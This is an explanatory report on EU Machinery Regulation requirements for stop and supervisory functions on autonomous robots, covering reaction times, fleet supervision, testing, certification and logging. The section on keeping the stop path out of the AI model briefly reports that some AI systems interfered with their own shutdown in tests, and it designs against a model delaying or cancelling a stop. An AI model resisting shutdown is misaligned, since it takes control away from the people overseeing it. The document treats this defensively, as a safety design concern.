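Section 3.2.4 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant". The Regulation defines a supervisory function as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can send the machinery limited orders.

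The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its working area. The system must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The supervisory function must allow the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. A supervisor could use the function to send the warehouse vehicle to a parking bay after a fault, but not to steer it through its deliveries.

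These orders are allowed to work only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are operational. This condition is sensible for starting and moving, but read literally, it would also block a remote stop just when the camera picture or the scanner had failed. A designer should apply the condition only to starting and moving and accept a stop order at any time, which also fits the Regulation's rule that stopping must be unimpeded.

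The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active, but the text does not define "active". Surveillance is non-permanent, so the supervisor is allowed to look away, but it is unclear whether a connected screen in an empty room would meet the requirement. The duty to alert a supervisor would make little sense if nobody were available to respond, so a maker should assume that somebody has to be on duty.

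The Regulation requires the machine to perform its safety functions by itself even while it carries out a remote order, so the scanner must still stop the vehicle if the supervisor starts it with someone in its path. The machine must also work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles, or both. HMS Networks describes the resulting design as two safety circuits. A fast one on the vehicle detects pedestrians, while a slower external one, for functions such as the remote stop, can tolerate cycle times of up to several hundred milliseconds.

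### Driverless machines in open fields

This arrangement is hard to apply on farmland, which is seldom fenced and which anyone may walk across. In *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025), KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, demands that manufacturers treat the danger zones as generally accessible to the public. It also demands that the machines reliably detect workers and third parties, particularly children and people with impaired abilities. Test dummies should represent adults and children in everyday clothes who are standing, kneeling or lying down. KAN considers the driver-assistance systems now on farm machines inadequate for this purpose.

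The requirements also cover the implement behind the tractor. If the tractor's safety system detects that the combination of tractor and implement is unsafe, it should prevent the tractor from moving off.

KAN sees a potential safety benefit in driverless farm machines, which could greatly reduce accidents caused by climbing on and off. These make up at least half of all accidents with manually operated farm machinery. But KAN's *Driverless* reports that safety representatives found the first international standards documents on driverless machines unsatisfactory.

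The position paper prioritises technical measures over organisational ones and gives a remote supervisor no protective role. This is sound because a driverless tractor at 3 m/s travels 9 m in the three seconds the supervisor might need to stop it, and a child lying in a tall crop may not appear on the screen.

Jean-Christophe Blaise of the French safety institute INRS reaches a similar conclusion in KAN's *Driverless mobile machines* (2025). Technical measures cannot eliminate collisions on a machine with a driver, so the driver is responsible for using it safely. Driverless machines need a means of prevention that does not rely on human intervention. Blaise acknowledges that current sensors cannot cover every situation and recommends clear working areas, signs and training to deal with the remaining risk. These measures suit a factory better than a field, where people who wander in, such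 as children, will not have been trained. Until detection is good enough, a machine in an open field should be slow and light, or work behind a temporary barrier.

### How far the robot travels before a person can stop it

Suppose a remote supervisor watches the warehouse vehicle through its camera. The picture and the stop command together take 1 s to transmit, and the supervisor needs 2 s to react. At 1.5 m/s, the vehicle travels 4.5 m before braking begins. The brakes then need 0.12 s to close and 0.75 m to stop it, so it comes to rest after about 5.4 m, compared with 1.08 m when its own scanner triggers the stop.

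A person walking toward the vehicle at 1.6 m/s covers 6.6 m in the same time, so the supervisor would have to recognise the danger while the two were still 12 m apart. In a busy warehouse, most people 12 m away will turn or step aside before they reach the vehicle, so a cautious supervisor would have to stop it constantly.

Better buttons would save very little of this distance. Collins had 12 young men watch a robot arm and hit a stop button when it moved erratically. The hand movement took 0.11 to 0.17 s on average, depending on the size and place of the button. A better button could therefore save at most about 0.06 s, or 9 cm of the vehicle's travel. The timer started only when the hand moved, so these times exclude the time needed to notice the fault.

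Takeover times measured in driving research include that time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with an overall average of 2.72 s. The table applies these times to the warehouse vehicle and adds the 1 s of transmission delay.

| Takeover time | Distance before braking begins |
|---|---|
| 0.69 s, the fastest study | 2.5 m |
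| 2 s, the assumption above | 4.5 m |
| 2.72 s, the average | 5.6 m |
| 19.79 s, the slowest study | 31.2 m |

Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were doing demanding side tasks. These figures come from drivers, who can feel a car brake or swerve. A remote supervisor who is busy with another robot has fewer cues and will probably be slower than the average driver.

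### Noticing the failure at all

Experienced supervisors can be slower to intervene than novices. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot eventually got stuck or stopped making progress, and participants could intervene once by giving it a new destination. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself.

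Patience was often reasonable there because a stuck robot was not endangering anyone, but it would be harmful in front of a moving vehicle. Employers who choose experienced supervisors should therefore train them to stop first when people are nearby and investigate afterwards. Only five participants counted as experienced, so the result is better evidence that strategies differ than of how much they differ.

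Neither this experiment nor Collins's measured how often a supervisor would miss a rare failure late in a quiet shift. Collins told his subjects to expect many malfunctions, and the tunnel participants knew their task was to watch for trouble. Long, uneventful monitoring is harder. The Machinery Regulation's ergonomic principles include avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, so a robot that needs someone to watch it closely all day is badly designed, even if it has a good stop button.

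Alerts can prompt people to intervene, but too many teach people to ignore them. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared simple rules with a learned alert policy. One rule raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in over 12 s. The learned policy, trained on 134 simulated missions, took into account whether the robot could make progress alone and whether help was likely to be useful. In simulation and in a study with a real robot, it reduced unnecessary alerts, improved exploration and supported novices without making experts perform worse.

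This learned policy is a good way to ration requests from stuck robots, but not to filter safety alarms. Its training rewarded newly explored area, and stopping a robot that is about to hit someone adds none, so alarms of that kind should bypass the policy.

### One supervisor and many robots

A supervisor who checks the camera feeds of 20 vehicles in turn, spending 3 s on each, sees each one only once a minute. A vehicle that goes wrong at a random moment therefore drives for 30 s on average before the supervisor looks at it, covering 45 m at 1.5 m/s.

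Alerts let the supervisor turn directly to the robot that needs help, but several robots may need help at once. The next table assumes that each robot works for an average of 30 minutes between requests and that each request takes an average of two minutes to handle, with both times varying at random.

| Robots per supervisor | Chance that the supervisor is already busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
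| 5 | 25% | 36 s |
| 10 | 54% | 1.9 min |
| 15 | 78% | 4.6 min |
| 20 | 94% | 9.9 min |

Robots should stop before they request help, so that these delays only slow their work. Even the shortest average wait, 36 s, is far too long if a robot keeps moving until somebody stops it, because the warehouse vehicle would travel 54 m in that time. The calculation of waiting times assumes that requests are independent, but a network fault or a power cut can make them all arrive together, as Waymo found in San Francisco.

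Research has not settled how many robots one person can handle. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operation at road works, describes open questions about the largest feasible number of vehicles, the burden of switching between them and the extra operators needed when one vehicle requires a takeover. In *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (2026), an autonomous system took 5.1 per cent longer than a human operator to drive a single robot along a route, but it could control several robots across different camera views. The researchers found this too demanding for one person but did not measure how many robots a person could control.

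### Real control or misplaced blame

A stop button can shift blame to the operator, because after an accident the manufacturer can point out that the supervisor had a button and failed to press it in time. This defence is unfair when a hazard develops too fast for the supervisor to respond. If a worker steps out 3 m in front of the warehouse vehicle and stands still, the vehicle would reach the worker in 2 s, but the remote supervisor needs 3 s to start the brakes. Even a diligent supervisor could not prevent the collision. The remote staff in the Cruise accident were also too late to keep the car from moving off.

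The stop button gives people control over slow or persistent hazards, such as a vehicle leaning on a rack, a robot that keeps hitting the same obstacle, or an arm pressing on someone. It is also one of the few measures that can deal with a hazard missing from the risk assessment. A clearly marked button might have let Kenji Urada's colleagues stop the robot that crushed him.

For each hazard, a manufacturer can tell the two cases apart by comparing the time from the first visible sign to the injury with the time a person needs to notice, decide and act, including any wait for a busy supervisor. If the person needs longer, the manufacturer should not count the button as reducing that risk in the risk assessment. An employer who later raises the number of robots per supervisor has to repeat the comparison. In the example above, going from five robots to 20 lengthens the average wait from 36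 s to almost ten minutes, and whoever approved the change is responsible for that delay.

The European Union's rules mostly support this division of responsibility, because they require autonomous mobile machinery to perform its safety functions without the supervisor. But they don't limit how many machines one person may supervise, so an employer could assign a supervisor more machines than anyone could supervise well.

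### Keeping the stop path out of the AI model

The stop signal should run from the button through a safety controller to the brakes or power switches, without passing through the AI model that drives the robot. A learned model has no performance level, so a stop that ran through it would have none either. The model may also be the part that has gone wrong. A vision-language-action model has to interpret the word "stop" like any other instruction, and a change of wording can make such a model fail. Some AI systems have also interfered with their own shutdown in tests.

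Spoken commands can be a useful extra if the robot also has a hardware emergency stop, as MammoBot does. The safety controller can report a stop to the model that plans tasks, so that the model discards its old plan. The connection should be one-way so that the model cannot delay or cancel the stop. On a walking robot, the balancing program has to be part of the stop path, which is a strong reason to keep that program separate from the model.

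An independent wire is not enough if the model or anyone on the network can change the safety settings, for example by lengthening the radio timeout or shrinking the scanner zone. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely and must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. This evidence helps investigators, but access restrictions are needed to prevent a wrong setting from taking effect.

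Attackers can jam a radio link or replay recorded messages over it. Jamming triggers the passive stop, which is safe for people around a warehouse vehicle but could halt a whole fleet. Replay is more dangerous, because the vehicle might accept the recorded messages as valid and keep driving after the real control station has stopped transmitting. A counter or time stamp in each message lets the receiver reject old ones. The draft of IEC 62745 includes protection levels for both kinds of attack.

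The draft also requires a key, an access code or a similar barrier against unauthorised use of a wireless control station. Designers should apply that barrier to starting, moving and changing settings, but not to the emergency stop, which has to work for anyone, including people without the key or code.

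## Testing, certifying and monitoring the stop function

Calculated failure rates and stopping distances describe the stop function as designed. The manufacturer must then show that the finished machine performs as calculated, follow the correct legal route to the CE mark, and keep checking the stop function on machines already in use. Tests work well for much of this, but they cannot on their own establish a rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours.

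### From a written requirement to a test

The work starts with a requirement that a machine can clearly pass or fail. For the warehouse vehicle, the requirement might be that when the scanner detects a person or fails its self-test, the vehicle stops within 1.47 s and 1.27 m at full load, at PL d, and that after a failed self-test it stays stopped until someone resets it. These figures assume brakes 20 per cent weaker than new. The vehicle would meet a limit of 1.22 s only until its brake linings wore. The longer limit requires a larger scanner zone, 3.6 m instead of 3.0 m.

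Engineers then carry out a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they ask how each part could fail, what the vehicle would do, and what would reveal the failure. A contactor, for example, can fail open, which stops the vehicle needlessly, or weld shut, which keeps the power on. The vehicle therefore needs a second contactor in series, and a feedback contact that reveals the weld before the next start.

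Fault injection checks these answers on the machine. Engineers deliberately break a part or a link, or imitate the break, and observe the result. A short test plan for the vehicle could look like this:

| Test | What the engineers do | The vehicle passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping performance | Load it to 300 kg, fit worn brakes, drive at 1.5 m/s and trigger the scanner ten times | The longest stop takes no more than 1.47 s and 1.27 m |
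| Blind scanner | Disable the light receiver at full speed | It stops within the same limits and stays stopped when the receiver recovers |
| Short circuit | Connect one "clear" wire to the 24-volt supply | The test pulses reveal the fault and the vehicle stops |
| Welded contactor | Hold one contactor closed | The other cuts the power, and the vehicle cannot restart |
| Frozen program | Halt the driving program at full speed | The watchdog closes the brakes |
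| Lost brake | Hold one of two brakes open at full speed | It still stops within the limits |

The vehicle would probably fail the last test. If two working brakes share the work equally, one alone slows the vehicle at 0.75 m/s², so it needs 1.83 m to stop. A person walking toward it would have to be 5.4 m away when the scanner reacted, which is well outside the zone. The maker could fit stronger brakes so that one is enough, but both together might then throw the load off. Testing each brake separately at the start of every shift is less likely to dislodge the load, but if a brake fails after the test, the fault goes unnoticed until the next test.

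Engineers should also inject faults at top speed, in bends and halfway through braking, because a vehicle that handles a fault at standstill may not handle it while moving. If a fault goes undetected, they should leave it in place and add a second.

ISO 13849-2, the part of the standard on validation, calls for analysis and tests to confirm that the finished function meets its specification. It lists faults to consider in mechanical, hydraulic, pneumatic and electrical parts. A designer may exclude a fault, such as a short circuit between wires in separate protected cables, but has to justify the exclusion. People who did not design the function should validate it, since a designer who overlooked a fault in the circuit will probably overlook it again in the test plan.

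Some tests should also be simple enough to repeat in the warehouse. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to let users test the safety functions, where applicable, and to supply the equipment and any instructions they need. A warehouse worker can check that the vehicle stops for a test object, but should not carry out tests that involve short-circuiting wires.

### What a run of successes proves

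Suppose each stop has the same unknown chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p at which such a run would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The Siemens humanoid stopped successfully in all twelve trials of its communication-loss test, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 22 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The trials covered four different faults three times each, and three successes only lower the limit for any one fault to 63 per cent.

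| Trials without a failure | Upper limit for the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The example vehicle stops for people about 20 times an hour. Even 299 faultless trials would not rule out an average of one failed stop every five hours.

For a rate per hour, the required test time is about 3 divided by the rate, which gives the three million failure-free hours for PL d. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours. The test conditions also have to resemble real use, because a year of driving around an empty hall provides almost no evidence about how a vehicle performs in crowded aisles.

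Component data help because manufacturers can test parts much faster than customers wear them out. A contactor that switches once a second completes a million cycles in under twelve days, which would take more than ten years on the vehicle. The manufacturer can run dozens at once until they fail.

The PFHD calculation then combines the parts, and fault injection confirms one of its main assumptions, that the vehicle detects a failed channel and stops. Together they can justify a dangerous failure rate far lower than anyone could measure. The result still depends on the requirement being right, because if it gives the wrong walking speed, a vehicle can pass every test and still stop too late.

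This method is much less useful for a neural network that recognises people. The network's errors do not come from wear, so bench tests of parts cannot predict them. An article in DGUV Forum (2025), a magazine of the German accident insurers, concludes that classical methods cannot provide a rigorous safety proof for AI systems. These systems are deterministic at their core, but tiny changes in conditions can make their behaviour look random.

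The maker can still use a count of successes to support a claim about the miss rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 independent encounters without a miss. A thousand images of the same worker in the same light are closer to one encounter than to a thousand, because they are not independent.

### When the manufacturer may certify itself

The Machinery Regulation offers three routes to the CE mark, depending on whether and where Annex I lists the product.

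| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Not listed in Annex I, such as an ordinary warehouse vehicle | The manufacturer |
| Listed in Part B, such as a separately sold scanner that detects people | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and it follows them; otherwise a notified body |
| Listed in Part A, including safety functions that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour | A notified body in every case |

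A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state has authorised. It can examine a specimen of the design, approve and audit the maker's whole quality system, or check each machine. The body's identification number then appears after the CE mark, so a buyer can tell that it took part.

If a machine has a built-in safety system that learns, the outside assessment covers only that system. A vehicle maker can also buy a learning component that a notified body has already assessed, and does not need a second assessment just for installing it. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French analysis of the Omnibus, makers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment of the AI under the AI Act.

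Self-certification in Part B depends on standards, and not all of them were ready in 2026. According to the European Commission's draft minutes from April, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), reviewers had nearly finished checking about 670 existing standards against the new Regulation, but the Commission was still preparing its first decision to list standards under it. The standards still had gaps on AI and protection against tampering, so some manufacturers that used to self-certify may need a notified body. Certificates issued under the old directive stay valid until they expire, but a notified body may have to issue a supplementary one for AI or cybersecurity.

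### Does a frozen model evolve by itself?

The maker of the vehicle's braking network trains it, fixes its weights and installs the same copy in every vehicle. The network does not learn from its use in the warehouse. The Regulation does not define "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers this network.

Whether the network counts matters most to a maker that builds its own network into its own vehicle. If it counts, Part A applies and a notified body must assess it. If it does not, neither part of Annex I lists the vehicle, and the maker may certify the network without a notified body, however hard the network is to verify. The network would then also fall outside the high-risk class, so the AI requirements due by 2028 would not apply to it.

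If a maker sells the same camera and network separately as a device for detecting people, the network would be high-risk on either reading of "self-evolving". Part B already lists such devices, and the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat Part B products as subject to outside assessment for classification purposes, even when the maker chooses to certify them itself.

Under an explanatory recital, the rule does not cover software that can neither learn nor evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The frozen network fits the first half of this description but hardly the second, since nobody programmed how it recognises a person. Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA, places learning systems and fixed programs at two extremes, with many gradations between them. A network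 that the maker retrains every month on images from its fleet falls between the two.

Industry and certifiers disagree about whether Part A covers frozen AI models, which no longer learn after training. *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), a presentation from the Austrian industry association Metalltechnische Industrie, places fully trained AI outside Part A. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that Part A covers frozen models because their behaviour emerged from learning and is hard to predict. Each position serves its holder's financial interest, since manufacturers pay for assessments and Intertek sells them.

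The narrow reading fits the wording better. Every machine-learning model is trained, so if training alone made behaviour self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning". Boy and Juncker (2024), in *Control systems in the new regulation*, treat machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, which supports this reading. Their view carries some weight because Boy leads the group drafting the Commission's guidance on AI safety functions.

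The broad reading fits the purpose better. Another recital lists data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network is just as opaque and dependent on its data as one that keeps learning. The narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning. DGUV Test, the German accident insurers' testing and certification system, holds that such systems must not have a dangerous influence on safety functions. If makers follow that principle, the narrow reading would leave the category nearly empty.

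The Commission has not settled the matter. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentioned a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page last updated on 11 November, lists four published chapters of the official guide, none on AI. The drafting group had not yet fully approved the AI draft. The finished guide will not be binding, so a court could read the Regulation differently.

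In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry associations asked to delay the outside assessment of learning systems until at least 24 months after the guide had settled the meaning. Their complaint about uncertainty is fair, but such a long delay would leave the systems that are hardest to verify without an outside check. Until the guide appears, the safest course is to involve a notified body. Manufacturers can also avoid the question by using a certified scanner to provide the protective stop and claiming no risk reduction for the network.

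### Logs and monitoring in use

The Regulation requires records of safety decisions to be kept for one year, but only for machines with self-evolving behaviour, so it is again unclear whether the duty covers frozen models. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, compares this duty with the AI Act, which requires event logs to be kept for at least six months. A company subject to both laws may have to keep different data for different periods.

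Neither this record nor the five-year log of interventions has a prescribed list of data fields. The industry associations complained that manufacturers had no information about what authorities expect from the log. EN 50742, a European standard on protection against corruption, should help, and the standards bodies aimed to publish it in October 2026.

A useful record of each stop would contain the trigger, the speed, the time to standstill, the distance and the software version. At 100 bytes per stop, these records would take up less than 10 megabytes a year on the schedule assumed for the contactor (16 hours a day, 300 days a year). Camera images recorded at one megabyte per second would take up about 17 terabytes a year for the same vehicle, so a maker would normally keep only the images from the seconds around each stop.

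Such records can reveal wear early. If a vehicle's stopping distance rises from 1.08 m toward the 1.27 m limit, the operator can replace the brake linings before it gets there. The records also supply more test hours than any maker could accumulate before deployment. On this schedule, 10,000 vehicles accumulate three million hours in about 23 days. But the hours count as failure-free only if the log reliably records failures, and people are already walking among the vehicles while those hours accumulate.

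### Updates that create a new manufacturer

A change after sale is a substantial modification only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either extra measures for stability or strength, or new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to alter the safety control system. Whoever makes such a change in a professional capacity takes on the manufacturer's duties and must reassess the modified machine.

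| Change to the warehouse vehicle | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The maker installs an update that its original risk assessment covered | Not a substantial modification |
| The warehouse adds an unplanned robot arm, which needs a new scanner and changes to the safety controller | A substantial modification, with the warehouse as manufacturer |
| The warehouse raises the top speed to 2 m/s and enlarges the existing scanner's zone | Probably not a substantial modification |

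In the third case, an error in the new zone could injure someone, but the definition, read literally, does not cover the change because it adds no protective device. The maker should still lock the speed and zone settings, because the Regulation separately prohibits changes to settings that could lead to hazardous situations. Official guidance may clarify what the definition covers, but the Editorial Group reported slow progress on this subject too.

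Even a planned update can invalidate test results. After retraining the network, the maker needs to repeat the recognition tests, including those the old version passed. It does not need to repeat the welded-contactor test if the hardware and safety controller are unchanged. The maker can tell which tests an update affects if it links every result to a software version.

### Incident reports and recalls

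Manufacturers who have reason to believe that a machine does not comply must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the machine also presents a risk, they must immediately inform the authorities in every member state where they supplied it. Importers have similar duties. Where the risks justify it, manufacturers must also test samples of machines on the market and, if necessary, keep a register of complaints, faulty machines and recalls.

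These duties apply only when the vehicle does not comply with the requirements. If a vehicle that meets every requirement injures someone, the manufacturer's general duties in the Regulation do not oblige it to file a report. The coming AI requirements should add a duty to report serious incidents for high-risk systems.

The Regulation defines a recall as a measure to get products back from users. A software update like the one in the Cruise recall would therefore count in Europe as a corrective action rather than a recall if the vehicles stayed where they were. The maker must still inform the authorities of the risk, even if it can repair the whole fleet overnight.

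Fleet records can help a maker judge when it has reason to believe that something is wrong. Ten thousand vehicles on the schedule above run for 48 million hours a year, so if their stop functions just met the PL d limit, they would average 48 dangerous failures a year. More than 60 in a year would be unlikely if the stop functions met that limit. For a programming error, one confirmed case is enough, because every vehicle with that software version has the same error.

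### What accident records show

Accident records rarely distinguish a stop that failed from one that somebody bypassed or that nobody fitted. Layne's count of 41 robot-related deaths is the largest set discussed here, and its high share of maintenance cases suggests that restarts and bypassed safeguards matter a great deal. But the count leaves out non-fatal injuries and does not divide the deaths by what happened to the stop. Individual cases give more detail:

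| Case | What happened to the stop |
|---|---|
| Storage vehicle, Michigan, 1979 | Absent: nothing linked a person's presence to the brakes |
| Robot arm, Japan, 1981 | Unused: colleagues did not know that opening the fence would cut the power |
| Die-casting robot, United States, 1984 | Bypassed: the operator did not use the interlocked entrance |
| Robot with a light-beam sensor | Cancelled: cleaning the reflector restored the signal |
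| Laser-guided forklift | Did not last: the machine reactivated while a worker removed debris |

None of these accounts describes a stop that received its signal but failed to halt the machine because of a broken part. PFHD measures that kind of failure, so a maker who improves only the PFHD may not address the more common causes. But five cases are weak evidence, and they are not a random sample. Even if they were, failed parts could still account for up to 45 per cent of accidents, by the same calculation as for the twelve trials.

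Europe is trying to collect better accident data. The European Commission's *MEG meeting minutes* (2025) give 20 July 2025 as the deadline for member states to submit their data, with new submissions every five years. The Commission uses the data to decide which machines belong in Annex I. But member states only have to report on categories already in Annex I, or on others whose absence concerns them. Robots are not themselves a category, so accidents with an ordinary robot arm can easily be left out of the submissions.

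The Commission's contractor also found that national data were inconsistent and had limited detail. It tried to include accidents outside work from the European Injury Database, but the data structures were incompatible. This leaves a gap in the data, particularly for delivery and household robots. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report by the construction equipment makers' association CECE, adds that design faults are hard to separate from misuse in the available European data.

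Accident reports would be more useful with a few extra fields than with a larger count of accidents. The fields would record whether the machine had a stop for the hazard involved, whether anything triggered it, whether the machine halted, and whether it restarted. Manufacturers' logs could supply some of this information, including how often people reset a stop within seconds. Mahler notes that other laws might require companies to disclose the logs that the Regulation reserves for authorities, so injured workers may have to rely on those laws to find out whether the stop worked.
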